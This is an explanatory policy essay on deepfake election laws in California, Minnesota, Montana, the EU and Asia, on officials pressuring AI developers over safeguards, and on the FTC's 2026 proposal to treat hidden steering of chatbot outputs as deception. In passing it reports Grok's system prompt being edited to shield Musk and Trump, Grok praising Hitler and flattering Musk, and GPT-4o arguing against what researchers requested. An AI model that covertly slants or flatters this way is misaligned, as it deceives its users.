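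A later case also left the question open. In 2026 Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. The judge denied an injunction, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

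Whether the law treats a chatbot's answer as speech or as a product will matter most when the answer is unintentionally wrong, such as when a chatbot gives Arizona voters the wrong deadline. If the answer is ordinary speech, a state can do little about it. If it is closer to a faulty product, the state could require testing or let voters sue. Developers can compare themselves to editors, but nobody at the company intended the chatbot's statement. The user's right to receive information is a better argument for protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent, though few users would invoke it to defend a wrong deadline.

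### The parody of Kamala Harris

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video that day without that word, and his post got more than 100 million views. California Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". On September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute write in *Kohls v. Bonta* that he sued within minutes.

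One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed fakes. It covered realistic AI-made or altered media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't, if the media was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election, and anyone who received the material could sue.

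AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in type at least as large as the largest other text. Judge John Mendez noted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that such a label would fill the frame of Kohls's video. He blocked nearly all of the law that October, two weeks after Newsom signed it. At that stage he left in place a rule requiring audio to carry a spoken notice at the beginning and end and every two minutes in between.

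Mendez made the result permanent on August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in dealing with them. He still found several faults in the law:

- It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one. A false video of the mayor rescuing a child from a flood would have been legal.
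- It gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than everyone else.
- It didn't require anyone to have been deceived or harmed, and it let people sue who had lost nothing.
- California had not shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking or a narrower ban, would fail.
- The compulsory label "would kill the joke".
- The law was too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might win some voters and lose others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would cause harm.

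California argued that the law didn't cover obvious parody because nobody would mistake it for a real recording. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video. When Mendez asked at a hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position. Comedians could therefore hardly be expected to know whether the law covered similar videos.

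The ruling is less persuasive on alternatives. Mendez relied partly on an expert for the plaintiffs who said that Grok and Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, were workable ways to check falsehoods at scale. But in this year's campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false claims in the video about James Talarico.

Mendez ruled against the second law, AB 2655, for a different reason. It would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). On August 5, 2025, he ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment, and his decision applied only to two platforms,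 according to Legal Newsline. Congress could remove this obstacle by amending Section 230, but it could not remove the constitutional objections to AB 2839 that way. It is also unclear whether Section 230 would protect a company from liability for text that its own chatbot writes.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The briefs both sides filed in early 2026 concern AB 2655. The appeal was still pending in March, when X's law firm announced its brief (Cahill, 2026). The permanent order against AB 2839 protects only Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and one other plaintiff. In principle, California could enforce the law against others, although they would cite Mendez's ruling.

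### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's 2023 law bans deepfakes meant to influence an election, even if they are labeled. It applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after voting begins. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it ten days after the California case began.

Kohls and Franson failed to get an injunction. Judge Laura Provinzino held that Kohls had no standing to seek one because Minnesota's law did not cover clearly labelled parody. Mendez had found that the wording of California's law did cover the same kind of video. Provinzino also excluded a statement by the state's expert on misinformation, who had used AI to help draft it and cited studies that did not exist. In February 2026 the federal appeals court upheld her decision on the injunction because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one, according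 to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

X brought its own case in 2025. Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she rejected X's Section 230 claim because the company had no evidence that it spread deepfakes to influence elections, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports. A law that requires such intent is hard for a platform to challenge because the platform is unlikely to break it. None of these rulings decided whether Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment.

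Montana's milder law allows AI-made ads that attack a candidate but requires them to carry a disclaimer in the last 60 days of a campaign. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that even this probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A label law can evidently fail for some of the same reasons as a ban if it singles out negative ads. The text from the Montana Legislature also requires a spoken disclaimer to last at least eight seconds, which is more than half of a 15-second radio spot.

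Watters protected only the plaintiffs, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee. Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that they had good reason to worry about enforcement because of complaints during the primary. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute write in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* that three complaints had been pending for months when the state's regulator conceded, on the eve of an August court hearing, that the leaflets were satire.

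### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a law on AI in campaigns. The main proposal is the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), or S. 1213, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced with Republican Josh Hawley and three other senators. The bill would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. OpenAI supports the bill.

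The bill avoids some of the faults Mendez found in AB 2839. It covers fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that damage one, and it exempts satire. But it would still restrict speech based on its subject, so it would face strict scrutiny. AI companies can easily support the bill because it penalizes those who distribute a fake rather than the company whose tool made it.

An earlier version cleared the Senate Rules Committee in May 2024 (Akin, *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*, 2024) but went no further. The current bill went to the same committee in March 2025, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it in August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Meanwhile, campaigns face many state laws with no consensus among them, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

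### Europe's marking rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act regulates how people disclose AI content, regardless of its message. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil it. For example, a film-maker might put the disclosure in the credits, a flexibility that California's rule on type size didn't allow.

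AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted report without a notice if its editor has checked it.

The EU revised the Act this summer in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave one extension under Article 50, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me*. Many people mistook this for a general delay. Under the revised dates, set out in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), new generators have had to mark their output since August 2, 2026, and generators already on the market had until December 2. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

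An American state could probably require the hidden marks, because they apply to every file regardless of its message and don't interfere with jokes. California's AI Transparency Act has a similar requirement. Large providers must put hidden data in AI-made images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. In 2025, legislators set the law's starting date as August 2, 2026. The EU's disclosure rule for deepfakes would be harder for a state to copy, because it makes individual speakers say something about their own work.

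### Labelling laws in Asia

China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go further than Europe's. Providers must add both a visible label and hidden data to text as well as pictures. Platforms must check for the hidden data and tell viewers whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. The "suspected" label covers files with no mark, which most labelling systems miss, but a platform can guess wrong and apply it to a genuine photograph.

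A user in China can ask for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. That record is a serious risk for someone who wants to criticise an official anonymously. China also requires chatbots to follow the government's political line, so its labels add to a system of censorship, whereas labels in Europe are meant to make censorship less necessary.

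South Korea combines labels with a ban. Since January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required providers to tell people when content is AI-made, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A separate election law, from the end of 2023, bans all campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban could apply even to a candidate who uses AI to make an honest video of their own speech in another language. An American court would almost certainly strike down a similar ban.

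India faced the same problem as California. Its first draft, in October 2025, would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture. The final rules, in force since February 2026, require only a prominent label, but they require platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order.

| Place | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Hidden marks on AI output; disclosure of deepfakes | In force, including for older systems |
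| China | Visible and hidden labels; checks by platforms | In force |
| South Korea | Notices on AI output | In force, without fines for now |
| South Korea | No campaign deepfakes for 90 days before a vote | In force |
| India | Prominent labels and hidden data | In force |
| California, AB 2839 | No harmful election deepfakes; labels on satire | Blocked for the three plaintiffs |
| California, AB 2655 | Platforms must remove reported deepfakes | Struck down in 2025; California appealed |
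| Minnesota | No deepfakes meant to influence an election | Courts declined to suspend it |
| Montana | Disclaimers on AI attack ads | Blocked for Bartel and his committee |
| United States, federal | S. 1213 | Not passed |

### Are such laws worth having?

The best argument for them is that other legal remedies can come too late. If someone posts a fake confession by a candidate on the Saturday before an election, the candidate may win a defamation case two years later, but the vote will stand. American judges usually answer that the remedy for false speech is more speech. But the classic statement of that principle, which Mendez quoted from a 1927 Supreme Court case, begins "If there be time", and the last weekend of a campaign may not leave enough time for a reply.

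Supporters can add that a label is milder than a ban. But a plain "AI-generated" notice only slightly reduces belief in a false post, and people who set out to deceive voters are unlikely to add one. An example is the consultant behind the calls that faked President Biden's voice to keep New Hampshire Democrats at home. A label law does make such people easier to punish, because a prosecutor has to prove only that the recording was AI-made and unlabelled, not what it meant. But other laws can sometimes be used to punish them. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under its existing rules on caller ID.

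Satirists have the clearest complaint, because a large notice can ruin a parody. Europe's approach shows that a legislature can avoid most of this damage by letting artists decide where to put the notice.

Selective enforcement is harder to prevent by careful drafting. The officials who enforce these laws belong to parties, and the fakes are often about their allies or opponents. Before Newsom signed California's bills, he had singled out a video mocking his own party's candidate. In Montana the complaints came to nothing, but they were pending against Bartel's committee for months of an election year. If an investigation ends after the vote, most of the harm to the speaker has already happened, even if the speaker is cleared.

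Laws that make platforms remove content also lead them to remove lawful content. Suppose that removing a lawful video costs a platform $10 in lost advertising and annoyed users, while leaving up an unlawful one costs $1,000 in legal fees. The platform will save money by removing any reported video with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. Campaigns would soon learn to report each other's videos. FIRE and TechFreedom (2026) filed a brief against AB 2655 in the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Section 230 rules out this kind of law.

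A narrower law would avoid most of these objections. Mendez suggested that California could limit its ban to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or to lies that interfere with voters. Such a law could apply to a leaflet, a cartoon or a robocall, whether or not it was made with AI, and a court could check the facts against the county's records instead of guessing how the content would affect a candidate's prospects. It would not cover the fake confession on the last Saturday, so an American candidate would still have to depend on defamation law, the platforms' own rules and whatever reporters could establish by Tuesday.

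## May officials press developers to add or drop safeguards?

Officials can change what a chatbot will write without passing a law. A regulator can send the developer a letter, open an inquiry or bring up a government contract, and the developer may change its safeguards to avoid trouble. Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. Under the First Amendment, officials may ask a company to add or drop a safeguard, but they may not threaten it to make it comply.

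Democrats have mostly asked AI developers for stronger safeguards against misinformation, while Republicans have mostly investigated safeguards as censorship. Republican pressure currently carries more weight because the Trump administration runs the agencies that buy AI and regulate how companies sell it. In July 2026, one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed treating some hidden steering of AI outputs as consumer deception.

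### Asking and threatening

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it wrote to distributors about titles it disliked, asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the letters had no legal force.

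The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the NRA alleged, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to urge companies to drop it, but not to use her power over insurers to punish its views. Courts distinguish a threat from a request by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

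Winning on that principle doesn't guarantee compensation. An appeals court later gave Vullo immunity from damages because it thought the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

A month after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about Biden administration officials who had urged social media platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown that officials were likely to cause future removals of their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

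A chatbot user would find causation even harder to prove. Suppose a chatbot stops helping people write posts against a vaccine mandate a month after a senator complains about such posts. The developer might have changed the model for its own reasons, or the refusals might depend on how requests are worded, and the user cannot inspect how the model was trained. The developer could sue more easily because it knows what officials told it. But it may choose to change the model quietly rather than fight an agency that regulates it or buys its products.

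### Developers' right to choose

Developers' claim to editorial rights rests mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because legislators believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts in a feed. A state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views.

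The ACLU (2026) argues that developers make similar choices when they decide what a model should write, what tone it should use and which sources it should rely on. Kazaryan (2026) makes the same argument on behalf of The Future of Free Speech in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* and adds that users have their own right to receive what the model writes.

The comparison is good but incomplete. *Moody* concerned posts people had written, while a chatbot produces new text that nobody at the company has seen. The Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI decide what counts as hateful.

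These doubts matter less for safeguards than for individual answers. When people at a company decide that its chatbot will not write false notices about polling places, they make a deliberate choice about content that *Moody* probably protects. A court could protect that rule and still treat the chatbot's giving a wrong registration deadline as a product defect.

### Letters and inquiries

Officials of both parties have written to AI companies. The table shows what each could do to a company that ignored the letter.

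| Official | Request | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Letitia James, New York attorney general, 2024 | Stronger election safeguards | Can investigate and sue |
| Senator Mark Warner, Democrat, March 2026 | Stronger safeguards | Can publicise the issue and propose laws |
| Representative Jim Jordan, Republican, March 2025 | Records about alleged AI censorship | Can issue subpoenas as a committee chairman |
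| Andrew Bailey, Missouri attorney general, July 2025 | Explanations for answers he thought biased against Trump | Could investigate and sue |

A letter from Warner is easier to ignore than the same letter from James, whose office can take a company to court. Neither official engages in unconstitutional coercion merely by asking for better safeguards. James would come much closer to it if she offered to drop an unrelated privacy investigation in return, similar to the deal Vullo allegedly offered the insurers.

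Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of their contacts with the Biden administration. He wanted to know whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Congress may properly investigate such pressure, and *Murthy* left its legality unresolved. But the investigation can also put pressure on companies, because they have a reason to have fewer safeguards if each discussion of one may be subpoenaed.

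Bailey's inquiry is harder to defend. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how chatbots responded when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Several put Trump last, and one declined to rank anyone. Bailey suggested that such answers might break Missouri's consumer-protection law. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so the chatbots had no correct answer to suppress. If a Democratic attorney general had demanded internal records because a chatbot ranked Joe Biden last, most of Bailey's supporters would probably have called it intimidation.

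The effect of this pressure is hard to measure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression and digital rights, argue that the FTC's 2025 request for complaints about social media censorship "seemed to work". They point to Meta's decision to loosen its rules on slurs against LGBTQ people. But Meta announced that change in January 2025, a month before the request, so the request can't have caused it. Meta may have anticipated pressure from the new administration or wanted the change anyway.

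Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. It would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech. It wouldn't apply to state officials such as James and Bailey.

### From government purchases to everyone's chatbot

The federal campaign against "ideological" AI began with the models the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its objections include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the system prompt. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public.

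The order alludes to a failure in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse people in historical settings where that diversity made no sense, such as German soldiers in 1943. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people. After users complained, it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

A government can usually choose what it buys, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accept that the order may be lawful for that reason. But the government is a large customer, and if maintaining a separate model for federal agencies is expensive, a developer may change the one that the public uses.

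In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The order also called for proposing a national law to Congress. The White House's AI framework, published in March 2026, included a way for Americans to seek redress if a federal agency tries to dictate what AI platforms tell them.

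The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, more than three months after the deadline. Both commissioners voted for it. Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026).

### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it mattered to the consumer's decisions. The proposed statement applies this test to AI in roughly five steps:

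1. AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
2. Consumers reasonably believe this. Someone who asks a factual question expects the system to try to answer it accurately.
3. A company that secretly steers the system towards another objective is therefore likely to mislead its users.
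4. The company's motive is no defence. It may be following its own politics, responding to public pressure or trying to comply with a state law.
5. If a state law requires such deception, it conflicts with Section 5, and federal law prevails.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the theory doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations. A chatbot might give the wrong deadline because it found an old web page, without anyone having steered it. The FTC is concerned with deliberate choices, such as training a model to correct what a developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

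A company can also avoid the problem by disclosing its aims. According to the FTC text in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it was prioritising objectives other than those users had requested or would expect. Small print would not be enough, and more surprising objectives would need more prominent notices.

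If a developer advertised a chatbot as accurate but secretly trained it to understate the side effects of a drug made by one of its investors, users would be right to feel cheated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company promises one thing and secretly designs another, but they disagree with the FTC about how much a company promises when it calls a product "helpful" or "reliable".

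### Which safeguards would count as deception?

Well-designed misinformation safeguards should mostly be permissible even under the FTC's theory, if it is applied fairly. A chatbot that refuses to write a false notice about a polling place doesn't mislead the person who asked, because the refusal is visible and usually follows a published rule. A link to an election office is also visible.

Officials have a better target in hidden changes, such as the edit to Grok's system prompt that excluded sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It is hard to think of a clearer example of undisclosed steering away from accuracy, yet according to BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), nearly all the FTC's own examples are hypothetical.

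Intent would matter in other cases, such as the posts in which GPT-4o argued the opposite of what researchers had requested. The FTC might call this deception if OpenAI had trained the model to do it, but it would be an ordinary error if the model had misinterpreted the instructions. The FTC would need OpenAI's internal records to tell which had happened.

The theory could go wrong on health questions. If the FTC deferred to the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, it could treat an accurate answer about the evidence as ideological steering. The developer might win in court years later, but making the answer vaguer in the meantime could save it money.

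### Is there a neutral model to return to?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners argue that the FTC has misunderstood how developers make language models. The text a model first learns from reflects what people have written and is not an objective record of the world. The model is hard to use until developers train it further, partly by having people choose between possible answers. These steps involve judgments about what a good answer is, so there is no unaltered, neutral version for developers to restore.

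The fact that all training involves judgment is a strong objection to assessing a whole model's ideology. Two fair-minded teams could disagree about how much space an answer on immigration should give to wages, crime or family separation, and neither answer would be the neutral one. The objection is weaker for individual facts. Election Day was November 3, 2026, however a developer trained its model, and a company that deliberately gave another date could not defend itself by saying that training involves judgment.

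The three groups also warn that the FTC would become an arbiter of truth. They compare this to an agency telling newspapers that, because they promised accuracy, they must change their editing or print a prominent notice about their ideology, which few people would consider consumer protection. They cite the CDC's page on autism and the White House's claim that the 2020 election was stolen as evidence that this administration would be a poor judge. They add that a later administration could use the same power against answers it disliked on climate change or American history.

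The FTC could reply that a newspaper's readers can all see the same page and compare it with a rival's, while a chatbot's user sees one private answer. That difference is a good reason to require more openness, but it doesn't make the government a better judge of which answers are ideological.

### Do consumers expect what the FTC thinks they expect?

Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, points out that when an implied claim isn't evident from a company's words, the FTC's own longstanding policy requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners say that the proposal cites no survey or consumer complaints as evidence of what people expect.

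They also cite the FTC's advertising examples as evidence against its position. xAI promotes Grok as "truth-seeking" and unfiltered, while Anthropic promotes Claude as safe, accurate and secure. These promises differ, so consumers have some reason to expect different behaviour. But both companies promise accuracy, which partly supports the FTC.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, cites surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI. General distrust doesn't quite refute the FTC's premise that consumers overwhelmingly trust a system to pursue their objectives. A woman may think that chatbots make too many mistakes but still assume that the developer has not deliberately distorted the answer to her question about a mortgage. Researchers could ask people what they assume about hidden objectives, and the FTC should have such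 evidence before it bases a national policy on this premise.

### What could a company be required to disclose?

The FTC presents disclosure as a way for companies to keep their design choices and avoid liability. Critics reply that the required notice would itself violate the First Amendment. A company that trains its model to avoid racial stereotypes may believe this makes the answers more accurate. Under the FTC's approach, it might have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, a claim it believes is false. The ACLU notes that courts have repeatedly rejected rules that made companies give their views on politically contested subjects.

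The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners suggest that a law might instead require companies to disclose facts, by publishing either a "model card" (a short technical description of the model) or the system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. Because the prompt already exists, publishing it wouldn't require a company to write a statement about its politics.

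Publishing Grok's system prompt would have exposed the instruction that protected Musk and Trump in its answers. Publishing a system prompt would reveal less about preferences that a developer builds in through training. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude with a sentence about not unduly altering people's political views, and such a sentence need not appear in the system prompt.

In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supports the FTC's proposal as "an important step" but wants it to go further because it overlooks propaganda from foreign governments. State media outlets publish a great deal, often without paywalls, so models learn from them and cite them. FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by an adversarial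 state.

That notice would be more useful than one about a company's ideology, because a reader can check who owns a news site. It would also leave the answer unchanged. But someone has to decide which governments are adversaries. FDD's list of countries that try to influence models includes Turkey, a NATO ally, and Qatar, which hosts a major American air base. Officials would find it harder to manipulate a rule that labelled every state-funded outlet, including those of friendly governments, though such a rule might put independent public broadcasters in the same category as propaganda.

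### Would the FTC be even-handed?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners expect the FTC to spare the administration's friends. They point out that in 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and flattered Musk absurdly. The FTC took no action against xAI, they write, and the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract soon after the Hitler episode.

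The contract is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar awards at about the same time. The administration's later treatment of Anthropic is more worrying. In February 2026, during a dispute over the company's terms for military use, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", ordered agencies to stop using its technology and threatened civil and criminal consequences. The dispute was not about misinformation safeguards, but other developers might reasonably worry about defending a safeguard that the president considered woke.

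A vague rule strengthens that worry. The FTC concedes that the line between bias and acceptable design "may be difficult to draw". Suppose a company thinks a safeguard has a 2% chance of leading to an investigation costing $10 million. The expected cost is $200,000, which may be more than the safeguard is worth to the company, even if its lawyers are sure they would win.

The FTC's statement would not be binding law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners compare it with a 2005 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) policy statement setting out principles for an open internet. When the FCC tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, a federal appeals court threw out its order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers. The FTC's statement also could not override a state law by itself. But distributors withdrew the books after the Rhode Island commission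 sent its letters, even though the letters had no legal force.

### Where the critics agree

Opposition to the proposal crosses political lines. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a free-market group, objects that the FTC assumes it can easily separate fact from opinion. Free Press (2026), which usually wants stricter platform rules, objects that the FTC would use consumer law to decide which AI content is ideologically true. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but also sees free-speech problems in the FTC's approach.

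Most of these groups could accept the ACLU's principle that the government may regulate what people do with AI more freely than what AI writes. A landlord's decision about who gets a flat is conduct even when a model makes it, so the law can forbid discrimination in it, whereas an essay a chatbot writes for a user about housing discrimination is expression. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let a job applicant proceed with a disparate-impact claim. The applicant had been rejected from more than 100 jobs that used Workday's screening tools.

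On this principle, Colorado's law is a poor example of compulsory deception. The revised law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It requires developers to provide documentation and requires notices to the people affected. It excludes systems not intended for such decisions, so it has little to do with what a general chatbot writes about history or politics. Cato's complaint about the law's disparate-impact standard seems to fit the original version better than this one.

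### Disparate impact and accuracy

The FTC's proposal also suggests that civil-rights laws may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Lawyers' Committee replies that the FTC has not identified one consumer whom a company deceived by complying with such a law. It warns that the proposal could discourage companies from obeying even long-established civil-rights laws, because doing so might attract an FTC investigation.

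Reducing a disparate impact often makes a system more accurate, as when a filter is corrected to stop mistaking harmless African American English for abuse. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men more often than women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a difference unrelated to their qualifications.

The two aims can conflict. A lender that required equal approval rates for every group might have to ignore information that predicts who will repay. But that conflict doesn't make compliance deceptive. A credit score is a prediction, and a lender that buys a scoring tool presumably expects it to be legal. The ACLU notes that the FTC itself says consumers would not expect a system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. They would hardly expect illegal discrimination either.

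The Commission issued a separate statement on disparate impact in August 2026. The comments on the July proposal don't address it, because the comment period had closed on July 31.

### Where the critics still differ

Civil-rights groups and free-speech groups want the FTC to withdraw its proposal for partly different reasons. Kazaryan argues that the government may not judge the truth or ideology of a model's answers or require balance. That argument would apply equally to a progressive agency that wanted models to say more about racism. The Lawyers' Committee mainly objects that the FTC has ignored real discrimination and is undermining the laws that address it. The group makes no First Amendment argument in its comment.

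The difference would matter if a state tried to correct bias in generated text or pictures. The Lawyers' Committee says the harms that the FTC overlooks include image generators under-representing some groups. If a state required generators to show women in half of all pictures of doctors, a civil-rights group might see the requirement as a remedy for a documented bias, while Kazaryan's argument would rule it out as compulsory balance. The ACLU, which works on both civil rights and free speech, would probably have to oppose it too, since a picture of a doctor is expression, not a hiring decision.

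The two groups also differ over what companies should do voluntarily. The Lawyers' Committee signed the June 2026 letter asking that chatbots redirect voters' questions, whereas The Future of Free Speech has criticised unnecessary refusals for years. The First Amendment doesn't settle that disagreement, because both groups are private.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted its July proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). At the end of August, the Federal Register entry still described it as proposed. If the Commission adopts it, developers may have to wait for an investigation before they can test its legal theory in court.
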